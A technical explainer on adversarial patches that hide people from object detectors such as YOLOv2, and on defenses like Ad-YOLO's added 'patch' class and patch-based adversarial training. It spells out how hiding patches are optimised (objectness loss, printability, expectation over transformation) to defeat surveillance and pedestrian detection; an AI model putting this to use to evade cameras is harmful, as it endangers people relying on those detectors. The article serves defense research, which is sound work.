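# Training Object Detectors to Recognize Adversarial Patches as a Class of Their Own

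## What is an adversarial patch, and how does it hide a person from a detector?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a score between 0 and 1. Security cameras use detectors to raise an alarm when somebody walks into view, and self-driving cars use them to find pedestrians and traffic signs. An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern that an attacker computes to make a detector err when the pattern appears in the scene. The patch can be a printed square of cardboard, and attackers often aim to make the detector miss the person holding it.

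One defense is to add a "patch" class to a detector's existing classes and train the detector to draw a box around any patch in the image. Whether this can work depends on what the detector computes and which of those values a patch changes.

### What a detector returns

Much of the early work on patch attacks and defenses used YOLOv2, a fast detector that Redmon and Farhadi (2016) introduced in *YOLO9000*. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once", because the network predicts every box in a single pass. It takes an image of 416 by 416 pixels and reduces it by a factor of 32, to a grid of 13 by 13 cells. For each cell, the network predicts five boxes by adjusting five anchor boxes, preset shapes that Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the boxes in their training data. The network therefore produces 845 boxes for every image, regardless of what the image contains.

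In this raw output a box is a row of numbers. Four of them, $t_x$, $t_y$, $t_w$ and $t_h$, fix its place and size:

$$b_x=\sigma(t_x)+c_x,\quad b_y=\sigma(t_y)+c_y,\quad b_w=p_w e^{t_w},\quad b_h=p_h e^{t_h}$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the corner of the grid cell, and $p_w$ and $p_h$ are the width and height of the anchor box. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the center of the box inside its cell.

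The fifth number is the objectness, a score for whether the box holds an object of any class. Redmon and Farhadi trained it to predict how well the box overlaps a real object. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels lowers it to 0.33.

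The remaining numbers for each box give the probability of each class, assuming the box holds an object. PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 20 classes, so each box has 25 numbers and the five boxes in a cell have 125. A box's score for a class is its objectness multiplied by the probability of that class. For example, a box with an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 as a person.

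Nearly all of the 845 boxes are junk or duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes the usual way to remove them. The program first discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes any other whose IoU with it exceeds a second threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. This removal of duplicates is called non-maximum suppression. Later detectors changed parts of this design. YOLOv8 has no anchor boxes, and YOLOv10 is trained to return one box per object, which leaves no duplicates to delete (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026).

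An attacker can hide from a detector by lowering the confidence scores of the boxes around them to below the detector's threshold, without changing where the boxes are. Several boxes usually cover one person, and if only the highest-scoring box falls below the threshold, the next highest takes its place. The attacker therefore has to get every box below it.

### Average precision

Researchers usually measure the damage in average precision (AP), which combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. A box counts as right if its IoU with a real object of its class exceeds a set level, commonly 0.5, but a second box on the same object counts as wrong. Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, and AP summarizes them over all thresholds for a single class.

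Suppose the test images show four people and the detector reports four "person" boxes. Three of the boxes are correct. The other, which scores 0.6, is around a coat stand, so the detector misses one person.

| Lowest score accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

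AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, after raising precision at each recall level to the highest value reached at that level or any higher one. Here it is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The last quarter of recall adds nothing because the detector never reaches it. If the person whose box scored 0.8 holds a working patch, that box disappears, the ranking becomes right, wrong, right, and AP falls to 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.42.

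Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. If this detector has only one other class, dogs, with an AP of 0.50, its mAP before the attack is 0.59. A detector's clean accuracy is its AP or mAP on images without patches.

Published figures may not be comparable because benchmarks calculate them differently. The 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC samples the curve at 11 values of recall, which would give 0.68 in the example. COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes, also averages over ten IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95. Terminology varies too, and *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reserves "mAP" for the average over IoU levels.

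### Computing a patch that hides people

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduced the attack that many later papers build on or test against. Earlier physical attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look the same. People vary in clothing, size and pose, may face toward or away from the camera, and have no fixed spot for a patch.

Thys and his co-authors started with a square of random pixels. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians from the Inria dataset to get a box around each person it detected. They then altered the current patch at random by rotating it up to 20 degrees either way, scaling it up or down, adding noise, and changing its brightness and contrast, and pasted it onto each person at a fixed position relative to the box. They ran the altered photographs through the detector in batches and used backpropagation,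 which normally serves to adjust a network's weights, to calculate how each pixel of the patch affected the detector's scores. An optimizer then changed the pixels to lower those scores, while the detector's weights stayed fixed.

This needs no labeled data because the detector supplies its own boxes. An attacker could use footage of the scene the target camera covers.

The random alterations simulate how printing, the surroundings and the camera change a real patch's appearance. In this method, called expectation over transformation, attack designers minimize the average loss over many images and simulated distortions so that the pattern does not depend on one favorable view. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) notes that adversarial patterns typically fail in the real world without this method.

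The quantity that the optimizer lowers has three parts:

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the loss term that trains the patch to hide a person. It is the highest objectness score that the detector gives to any box in the image. Minimizing this maximum also lowers the scores of other high-scoring boxes, because once the top score falls below another box's score, the optimizer lowers that score next.

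$L_{nps}$ is the non-printability score. For each pixel $p$ of the patch $P$ it takes the distance to the nearest color $c$ in a set $C$ of colors that a printer can produce, and adds these distances up:

$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p\in P}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

$L_{tv}$, the total variation, compares each pixel $p$ with its neighbor to the right and its neighbor below, and adds up the differences:

$$L_{tv}=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{(p-p_{\text{right}})^2+(p-p_{\text{below}})^2}$$

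The smoothness term is small for smooth patterns and large for speckled ones, whose fine grain a camera may not pick up. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much printability and smoothness matter relative to hiding the person, and Thys and colleagues chose them by trial.

They also tried two other targets in place of objectness: the probability of the class "person", and the product of the two. With the confidence threshold at 0.4, the detector still found this share of the people in the Inria test images:

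| What the people carried | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| No patch | 100 |
| A patch of random noise | 87.14 |
| A patch that lowers the class probability | 77.58 |
| A patch that lowers the product | 39.31 |
| A patch that lowers objectness | 26.46 |

Recall without a patch is 100% by construction, because the detector's own boxes served as the ground truth. A patch of random noise lowers recall by 13 points, presumably just by covering part of the body. A patch trained only to lower the class probability reduces recall by just ten points more than noise does. Thys and colleagues observed that this approach tends to switch the box to a different class. In one run that minimized the product of class probability and objectness, the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" score exceeded the "person" score. A patch trained to lower objectness is less tied to any one class, and it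 hid nearly three in four people.

They then printed a patch about 40 centimeters across and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked quite well but don't count successes and failures, so the filming is more a demonstration than a measurement. When the attack failed on the test images, the patch was usually off the center of the body. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design that first proposes regions and then classifies them.

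In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) found that the method cut the person AP of their YOLOv2 from 88.13% to 33.93%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a range of hiding patches, computed against each target, on 11 detectors. Without any defense, person AP averaged 30.74%, but it varied widely, with 21.73% for YOLOv2, 65.14% for YOLOv7 and 4.56% for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. A newer design is therefore not reliably safer. Two-stage designs are not reliably safer either, although Nguyen and colleagues relay a finding that detectors like Faster R-CNN are harder to attack because each of their features draws on a smaller area of the image. In the benchmark, Faster R-CNN did keep a person AP of 46.37%, but its close relative Mask R-CNN kept only 28.89%.

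Printed patches are weaker than these figures suggest. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 of them, AP was about 60% at close range and rose to 85% at nine meters. Changes in pose also make it harder for a patch to hide its wearer. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested patterns on rendered people in many poses. A patch of the 2019 type, tiled over the clothing, hid the wearer from YOLOv9 in 0.12% of cases, compared with 56.34% for their own whole-garment pattern.

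### Types of attack

A hiding attack uses a patch to make a detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack uses one to make the detector report an object that is not there. Both names come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018); other authors write "disappearance" and "creation", or "vanishing" and "fabrication". Both kinds of patch are computed in almost the same way, except that for an appearing attack the optimizer raises the score of a chosen class. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a patch on a road that a self-driving car's detector reports as a car, so that the vehicle brakes or swerves unnecessarily, while a bystander sees only a colored square.

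Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's structure and weights, which are needed to backpropagate to the pixels. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and typically computes the patch on another detector in the hope that it transfers. Braunegg and colleagues tested this by pasting appearing patches computed on Faster R-CNN into photographs. The patches produced the intended false object 50% of the time on Faster R-CNN itself, 37% on RetinaNet and 4% on SSD. When the same patches were printed and photographed in public places, the rates were 17%, 5% and zero. Access to the weights therefore helps a great deal, but even with it, the success rate fell by more than half when the patches were printed.

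In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defense and includes it in the optimization objective. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. An attacker may have all the weights of a detector with a patch class and still compute a patch without considering the "patch" score. An adaptive attacker would add that score to the loss and lower it along with the person score.

A patch that must still work after printing, at a distance and in bad light tends to be conspicuous. Braunegg and colleagues call this the "robustness-vs-blatancy trade-off". If people can spot such a pattern at a glance, a detector might learn to spot it too. Ji and colleagues tested this by adding a patch class to YOLOv2.

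## How is a detector taught to report a patch as an object?

Ji and colleagues built Ad-YOLO by adding a 21st class, "patch", to a YOLOv2 detector with the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. Ad-YOLO therefore returns patches in the same list of boxes as people, dogs and cars. The 2019 APRICOT study had already trained one detector on ordinary objects and patches together. Ji and colleagues used the idea to defend against attacks that hide people from a detector.

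### One more number per box

Ji and colleagues kept every layer of YOLOv2 except the last. With $n$ classes, YOLOv2 describes each box in $5+n$ numbers. Ad-YOLO adds one more, the probability of the class "patch". For a grid of $G$ by $G$ cells with $B$ anchor boxes in each, the output grows from $G^2B(5+n)$ numbers to $G^2B(5+n+1)$. With 20 classes, a 13 by 13 grid and five anchors, that is

$$13^2\times5\times25=21{,}125\quad\longrightarrow\quad13^2\times5\times26=21{,}970$$

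The difference is 845, one number for each box. The first figure matches the output size of 21,125 numbers in OpenVINO's specification for *yolo-v2-ava-0001*, a YOLOv2 trained on VOC.

The last layer is a 1 × 1 convolution, which computes each output number for a grid cell as a weighted sum of the values that the previous layers produced for that cell. Redmon and Farhadi put layers of 1,024 filters before it, so it receives 1,024 values per cell. For VOC, they gave it 125 filters, one for each of the 25 numbers predicted for each of five anchor boxes. The patch class needs five more filters, one per anchor box. Each has 1,024 weights and a constant, so the class adds 5,125 parameters, about one for every 10,000 of the 50.6 million that OpenVINO lists for the whole network. The other layers keep their structure, although training can still change their weights.

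Ad-YOLO multiplies the patch probability by objectness, as it does for every other class, so it can report a patch only if it gives the printed pattern a high objectness. Training therefore has to raise the network's objectness for a pattern that the attack of Thys and colleagues computes to keep objectness low everywhere in the image.

### Two labels on one photograph

The training data has three parts: photographs from the 2007 and 2012 editions of VOC, Inria's photographs of pedestrians, and Inria photographs with patches pasted onto the people. Ji and colleagues write the objective as

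$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\,L_\theta(x',y')$$

$$(x',y')=\begin{cases}(x,\;y) & x\in\text{VOC}\cup\text{Inria}\\(A(\delta,x,t),\;\hat{y}) & x\in\text{Inria},\;\delta\in\Phi\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L_\theta$ is the loss, $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is its list of labeled boxes. The function $A$ applies a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, to a patch $\delta$ from the training collection $\Phi$ and pastes it onto the photograph. The top line covers ordinary photographs with their original labels. The bottom line covers patched photographs, whose labels $\hat{y}$ are $y$ with patch boxes added.

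A photograph of one pedestrian starts with one box, labeled "person". After a patch is pasted onto the pedestrian, the photograph has two boxes, the original and a smaller one around the patch, labeled "patch". Training on this photograph teaches the network to detect the person and to report the patch as a separate object. The program that pastes the patch already has its coordinates, so nobody has to draw the second box by hand. Zheng and colleagues generated the patch labels for their benchmark this way.

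The unpatched photographs from VOC supply examples of the 19 classes that Inria's labels don't cover, which the network could otherwise lose its ability to detect. The unpatched Inria photographs presumably keep it from treating the look of an Inria street scene as evidence of a patch. Any poster or printed shirt in either collection counts as background or as part of a person, so these images also supply some examples of printed patterns that aren't patches, though nobody chose them for that purpose.

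Every patch in this mixture is on a person rather than on a wall, a car or a road, so the network gets no example of a patch by itself. Nothing in the objective prevents the network from learning the combination of person and patch instead of the patch alone.

### What the loss does with the second label

Ad-YOLO uses YOLOv2's loss and extends the class term to cover "patch". Two sources show how that loss handles labels: *region_loss.py*, a PyTorch version, and *YOLO v2 损失函数源码分析*, a commentary in Chinese on the original C code. For each labeled box, the program finds the grid cell that contains the box's center. It then compares the box's shape with the five anchors, as if they all had the same center, and picks the anchor with the highest IoU. The network's prediction for that anchor in that cell becomes responsible for the object.

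For a photograph of one person with one patch, the 845 predicted boxes get these targets:

| Predicted box | Target for objectness | Target for class |
|---|---|---|
| The one matched to the person | Its IoU with the person's labeled box | "person" |
| The one matched to the patch | Its IoU with the patch's labeled box | "patch" |
| Others whose IoU with either labeled box is above 0.6 | None | None |
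| All the rest | 0 | None |

In *region_loss.py*, the loss is

$$L=L_{box}+\frac{1}{2}\Big[5\sum_{\text{matched}}(o-\text{IoU})^2+\sum_{\text{background}}o^2\Big]-\sum_{\text{matched}}\ln p_c$$

where $o$ is a box's objectness, $p_c$ is the probability that it gives to its labeled class, and $L_{box}$ adds up the squared errors in position and size. The background boxes are those in the last row of the table. The factor of 5 compensates for how few matched boxes there are.

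The second label makes training raise the objectness of a box around the patch instead of lowering it. Take a square patch 40 centimeters wide on a person whose box is 170 centimeters tall and 60 wide. The patch lies inside the person's box, so their IoU is 1,600 / 10,200, or 0.16. If the photograph had only its "person" label, a predicted box that fitted tightly around the patch would therefore count as background, and training would push its objectness toward zero. Suppose this box has an objectness of 0.1 and an IoU of 0.7 with the patch. It adds 0.005 to the loss as background but 0.9 with the patch label, and that larger loss falls only if the objectness rises.

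### Building the Inria-Patch set

To learn what patches have in common, the network needs many varied patches that work as attacks. Ji and colleagues found that patches computed on the same model look fairly similar, while those computed on different models vary a great deal. They therefore produced several models by adversarial training (training each on attacked inputs with the correct labels) and computed patches against each one.

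1. They trained YOLOv2 on VOC to get a first model, $M_0$, and computed patches against it with the 2019 attack, using Inria photographs and the objectness loss.
2. They pasted these patches at random into the Inria photographs and retrained YOLOv2 on the result together with VOC. This gave $M_1$.
3. They computed new patches against $M_1$, retrained again to get $M_2$, and went around once more to get $M_3$.
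4. They attacked each of the four models five times, starting from a different initial patch each time. From each of these 20 runs they saved ten patches, at equal intervals during the optimization.

Inria-Patch contains 200 patches from four models, with five runs per model and ten patches per run. Of these, 160 were used to train Ad-YOLO and 40 were kept for testing.

The alternation between attacking and retraining has a compact form:

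$$\max_{\delta}\min_{\theta}\;\sum_x\Big[L_\theta(x_\delta,y)+L_\theta(x,y)\Big]$$

Here $x_\delta$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch $\delta$ pasted on. The inner minimum is the retraining, and the outer maximum is the attack on the retrained model. Once a detector has learned to find people despite the first patches, the next attack has to look for a different pattern, so the patches vary. Both versions of the photograph have the label $y$, and $\hat{y}$ does not appear, because Ji and colleagues gave the patched photographs only their ordinary labels while making the patches. $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ therefore learned to find the people but had no "patch" class to report.

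Adversarial training is normally used to make a model robust, but here it is used mainly to produce the patches. The retrained models are useful afterwards as a comparison for Ad-YOLO.

The 200 patches are less varied than their number suggests. They are snapshots from only 20 optimization runs, ten stages of the same patch from each, and all the runs used the same attack on four versions of one detector. Ji and colleagues don't specify whether they kept each run's snapshots together when they split the set into 160 and 40. If they divided it patch by patch, many of the 40 test patches closely resemble patches among the 160, and the test is weak evidence of how the detector handles patches from other sources.

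### When a person and a patch overlap

A patch on someone's chest lies entirely inside that person's box, so the method works only if the detector can report two objects in the same place. Ji and colleagues began by observing that YOLOv2 can do this. In the original YOLO, all the boxes in a grid cell shared one set of class probabilities, so a cell could report only one class. Redmon and Farhadi changed this in YOLOv2, which predicts objectness and class separately for every anchor box, so one cell can report both a person and a patch.

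Non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, is unlikely to remove the patch's box, even if the program compares boxes of different classes. The IoU threshold for removal is typically around 0.5, and the box of a 40-centimeter patch has an IoU of only 0.16 with its wearer's box.

The trouble comes if the person and the patch are both matched to the same anchor box. YOLOv2 turns the raw class outputs $z_i$ of a box into probabilities with a softmax:

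$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, which assumes that the classes are mutually exclusive. A higher probability for "person" therefore leaves less for "patch". If a box has an objectness of 0.8 and the two classes are equally probable, each can score at most 0.40. If "person" scores 0.72, "patch" can score at most 0.08. The box has only one position and size, so it could not outline both objects anyway.

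Training fails in a similar way. In *region_loss.py*, each anchor box in each cell holds one target. If a second labeled box matches the same anchor box in the same cell, its target overwrites the first. When the patch comes after the person in the list of labels, the person's label is lost, and the network learns from that photograph to report only a patch.

How often this happens depends on the anchors. The 2019 attack pastes the patch at the center of the person's box, so the two centers usually fall in the same cell, and only the difference in shape can separate them. One widely used set of YOLOv2 anchors measures roughly 18 × 22, 60 × 66, 107 × 175, 252 × 113 and 313 × 293 pixels. For the same 40-centimeter patch and 170-centimeter person, the matching rule gives:

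| Height of the person (pixels) | Width of the patch (pixels) | Anchor for the person | Anchor for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 60 | 107 × 175 | 60 × 66 |
| 96 | 23 | 60 × 66 | 18 × 22 |
| 48 | 11 | 18 × 22 | 18 × 22 |

With these anchors, the two labels collide when the person is less than about 60 pixels tall in a 416 × 416 image. Larger anchors make collisions more common. The limit would be about 125 pixels if the two smallest anchors measured 42 × 55 and 102 × 128 pixels. The problem may therefore affect people in the distance, but not people near the camera. A pattern that covers a whole garment, like the one Yan and colleagues tested, would be harder for the method at any distance, because its box has nearly the same center, size and shape as the wearer's.

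Ji and colleagues observed a related failure in crowds, where Ad-YOLO may miss a patch when one overlaps another, though it still finds the people. This could happen because the same anchor box would have to predict both patches when they are similar in size and their centers fall in the same cell, or simply because one patch partly covers the other.

Competition between the labels may also explain Ad-YOLO's failure against appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues computed patches that make YOLOv2 report a person and pasted them into photographs without people. They used Ad-YOLO to find the patches, painted over whatever it labeled "patch", and ran the target detector on the result. Person AP measures the attacker's success here, since every "person" detection is false. It was 35.43% for YOLOv2 without a defense and 35.13% with Ad-YOLO. For the five other detectors tested, it was slightly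 higher with Ad-YOLO.

They explain that Ad-YOLO labeled the patch a person because it kept its "person" class. This is consistent with how softmax works, since a pattern computed to raise the probability of "person" leaves little for "patch" in the same box. But the training data may matter as much. Ji and colleagues trained Ad-YOLO only on hiding patches placed on people, and these patches were neither hiding patches nor on people.

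### Detectors without an objectness score

Later work applies the method to newer detectors. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) introduces Ad_YOLO+, which adds a patch detection layer to YOLOv5x for use on autonomous robots. YOLOv5 still has an objectness score, which Ultralytics' *Detection Head* lists as an output of YOLOv1 through YOLOv5. YOLOv8 dropped this score. In Ultralytics' source code for the newer models, the final layers return only boxes and class scores.

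Adding a class to YOLOv8 is just as easy. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*, the network makes one prediction at each point of three grids (fine, medium and coarse). Each prediction has 64 numbers for the four edges of the box and one number per class, so adding a patch class to the 20 VOC classes would raise the total from 84 to 85. Separate branches compute the edges and the classes, and only the class branch would need a new final layer. With the example layer widths in Ultralytics' documentation, this adds 256 weights and one bias per grid, or 771 parameters in total.

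The labels "person" and "patch" would compete less in YOLOv8, which passes each class output through its own sigmoid instead of a joint softmax. A point could score 0.9 for both, though it would still predict only one box. But training assigns several points to each object, and Ultralytics describes the fine grids as finding small objects and the coarse grids as finding large ones, so a patch and its wearer would often be assigned to points on different grids. Some competition would remain, because a point assigned to the patch is trained to score high for "patch" and low for "person".

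The bigger difference between YOLOv2 and YOLOv8 is which scores a hiding attack has to lower. In YOLOv2, objectness multiplies every class score in a box, so a patch that lowers objectness everywhere hides its wearer and also keeps itself from being detected as a patch. YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so the attacker has to lower the "person" score directly, which doesn't require lowering the "patch" score too. An ordinary hiding patch should therefore be less likely to suppress its own label by accident, although an attacker who knows about the patch class can add its score to the loss. In YOLOv8, the patch label trains the "patch" output and, through it, the features that all classes share, rather than a general objectness score.

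Some of the newest designs also remove the grid. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) describes how the medium and large versions of YOLO27 use a transformer with a set of object queries, each of which can return one class and one box anywhere in the image. Separate queries could then detect a person and a patch even if their boxes coincided, which would eliminate the collisions over anchor boxes.

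## Does the patch label add anything to training on patched images?

Ad-YOLO differs from an ordinary YOLOv2 in both its training images and its labels. Ji and colleagues trained it on photographs of people with patches on them, which is adversarial training, and also labeled the patches. Adversarial training alone can teach a detector to find a person despite a patch. If most of Ad-YOLO's robustness comes from the patched photographs, someone who only needs to detect people could leave out the patch class.

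### Ad-YOLO and three adversarially trained detectors

Ji and colleagues compared Ad-YOLO with $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, the models that they had retrained on patched photographs without patch labels while building Inria-Patch. They ran a new white-box attack on each detector, lowering only objectness, and measured person AP:

| Detector | Patches in training | AP without an attack (%) | AP under white-box attack (%) |
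|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | None | 88.03 | 33.93 |
| $M_1$ | Unlabeled | 86.44 | 58.62 |
| $M_2$ | Unlabeled | 87.45 | 56.38 |
| $M_3$ | Unlabeled | 87.00 | 61.65 |
| Ad-YOLO | Labeled | 86.58 | 80.31 |

The attack lowers plain YOLOv2's score by 54 points, $M_3$'s by 25 and Ad-YOLO's by only 6. Training on unlabeled patches therefore made YOLOv2 much more robust, but Ad-YOLO still scores 19 points more than the best of the three retrained models. Longer training doesn't explain this gap, because each of these detectors trained for four days on four GPUs. Chance probably doesn't explain it either. Ji and colleagues give only one figure per detector. Since $M_2$ did slightly worse than $M_1$ despite an extra round, a difference of two or three points may be noise, but 19 points is much larger.

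But Ad-YOLO also had more patches to learn from. Its 160 training patches came from attacks on all four models, including $M_3$, whereas the patches used to train each retrained model came only from earlier rounds. Ji and colleagues don't specify how many patches each round used or whether it kept the earlier ones. They also don't report results for a detector trained on the same 160 patches without the label, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the label from that of the patches.

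### How much the choice of patches matters

Training on more varied patches can improve a defense even when the label stays the same. Zheng and colleagues retrained Ad-YOLO on their own, more varied collection and again used it to paint over patches for other detectors. Person AP rose from 65.54% to 72.07% against the 2019 attack, and by 5.6 to 7.6 points against four other attacks that the new training data covered. These figures measure masking rather than Ad-YOLO's own detection of people, so we can't tell from them how much of the 19 points comes from variety.

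Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested the effect of patch variety without a patch label. They put YOLOv10 through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, in which each person in a training photograph had a 25% chance of getting a patch. Runs differed in whether each round added one new patch or three, and in whether they retrained the detector on only the newest patches or on all the earlier ones too.

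They compared the patches with plain gray squares, which lower AP (here, COCO's average over IoU levels) from 0.59 to 0.52 just by covering people. In the runs with one new patch per round and no earlier ones, the adversarial patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst. With three new patches per round, the detectors generally did better, but each retrained detector did worse than its predecessor against the kind of patch the predecessor had trained on. Keeping the earlier patches removed this weakness.

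Ad-YOLO's training set resembles those of the runs that kept every round's patches, while $M_3$ may have trained on only the newest. Patch variety therefore probably explains some of the gap between Ad-YOLO and $M_3$. It didn't make YOLOv10 fully robust, since new patches still lowered the retrained detectors' AP. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't sufficient, but they didn't test a patch class.

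There is also evidence that training on varied patches can help very little. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv5 on COCO photographs with 50 patches computed to differ from each other, again without a patch label. Before this training, the detector missed 62.1% of the objects in patched test images. Afterwards it missed 16.2% with the same patches, but 58.8% with patches computed against the retrained detector. If YOLOv2 behaved this way, training on 160 unlabeled patches would leave its AP far below 80%, and most of the improvement would come from the label. But in Ji and colleagues' tests, training on unlabeled patches raised AP by more than 20 points against newly computed attacks. Results from one detector and attack clearly don't carry over to another, so only a direct comparison of training with and without the label can show whether the label helps.

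### The missing experiment

The comparison needs four detectors, and Ji and colleagues have tested two of them:

| Patches in training | Person AP without the label | Person AP with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Those used for $M_3$ | 61.65% | Unknown |
| The 160 from Inria-Patch | Unknown | 80.31% |

The difference between the two columns would measure the effect of the label, and the difference between the rows that of the patches. If only one more detector could be trained, it should be the one in the bottom row, trained on the 160 patches without the label. It would need the same photographs, patch positions, starting weights and number of training steps as Ad-YOLO, so that the two differed only in the patch boxes.

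Each detector would then be tested on patches computed against its own weights, from several random starting patterns. At the speeds Ji and colleagues report, training one more detector would take 16 GPU-days, and running five attacks on it and five on Ad-YOLO would take another ten. The attacks should lower the "person" score as well as objectness, because the patch label gives the patch's own box a high objectness. An attack that lowers only the highest objectness in the image may partly suppress that box instead of the person's.

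The test images should also include patches away from people. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that a detector trained with patches at a fixed place on each object can use the patch to locate the object's box. It would then look robust because the patch shows where the person is. Something like this may have happened to YOLOv5 in Lee and colleagues' experiment. After training, its mAP was 0.755 on images with the familiar patches and 0.468 on images without patches, although a patch should make an object harder to find.

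Ad-YOLO shows no such excess, since its AP is lower under attack than on clean images. But all the patches in its training and white-box test were on people, so a detector would score higher on that test if it took any patch as a sign of a person. Bayer and colleagues guarded against this by also pasting patches at random positions in half of their test images.

### Three ways to label a patched image

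A patched photograph of a pedestrian always keeps its "person" label. The choice is what to teach the network about a predicted box that fits tightly around the patch:

| Treatment of the patch | Target for the person's box | Target for the patch's box |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | "person" | None |
| Treat it as background | "person" | No object |
| Name it | "person" | "patch" |

A detector trained to ignore the patch only has to find the person as if the patch weren't there. It can give a box around the patch any score without affecting the loss. Adversarial training against hiding attacks usually aims for this, but leaving out the patch label doesn't quite achieve it in YOLOv2, because the loss counts boxes around an unlabeled patch as background. Ignoring the patch completely would require excluding those boxes from the loss.

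Treating the patch as background asks the network to report nothing there, which matters most against appearing attacks. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2021), in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, trained several detectors this way. A second network generated patches that made the detector report objects that weren't there, and the two networks took turns to learn. The detector's loss was

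$$L_D=L(x,y)+L(A(G(z,c),x,l,t),\,y)$$

$G(z,c)$ is the patch that the second network generates from random numbers $z$ to imitate class $c$. The function $A$ pastes it onto the photograph $x$ at position $l$ with transformation $t$. Both terms use the original labels $y$, so any object the detector predicts at the patch counts as an error.

The results depended heavily on which detector the attacker had used to compute the patches. Patches computed against the original Faster R-CNN cut its mAP to 3.86%, but the retrained version scored 33.06% on them, not far below the 36.39% it scored with squares of random noise. When Gittings and colleagues computed patches against the retrained version, its mAP fell to 5.63%. They suggest that the generator hadn't produced enough different attacks for the detector to learn from.

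Training a detector to label the patch is nearly the opposite of training it to treat the patch as background, because it must learn to give the patch a high objectness score instead of a low one. Gittings and colleagues object that the training of the APRICOT detector, which also had a patch class, was "not true adversarial training" because the patches stayed fixed throughout. Ad-YOLO also trained on fixed patches, although they came from several rounds of attack. The objection applies to the fixed patches rather than the label, since a program that computes new patches during training could label those too.

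Work on image classifiers suggests why giving attacks their own label might help. Adversarial training normally teaches a classifier to treat a picture of a cat and an attacked picture of the same cat alike. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) calls this too strict and adds a second, "dummy" class for each original one, so that the network can learn clean and attacked images separately. The program then converts any dummy-class prediction back to the original class. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) also doubles the number of classes, adding one for attacked cats, one for attacked dogs and so on.

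A classifier with only one extra class for all attacks can label an image as an attack or as the object it shows, but not both. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tried such a class and therefore counted "detected" attacks separately from "recovered" images, which the network assigned to their original class. A detector can return both labels, in two boxes, but this weakens the analogy with classifiers that have doubled classes. Ad-YOLO has one "person" class for people with and without patches, so the network must still treat them alike despite the patch label. At most, the label helps the network separate the patch's features from those of the person underneath.

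### Robust detectors without a patch class

The best recent results come from adversarial training with no patch label. PBCAT, a method by Li and colleagues, trains Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs with their original labels. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch at a random position inside its box. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 tiles and keeps the half whose pixels most affect the detector's loss. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. The patches and the noise change as the detector learns.

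They did compare PBCAT with a patch class. They ran adaptive white-box attacks on every detector. Besides the 2019 patch, they tested AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that covers the clothing, and AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern. Person AP was:

| Defense | No patch (%) | 2019 patch (%) | AdvTexture (%) | AdvCaT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
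| Adversarial training on noise alone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

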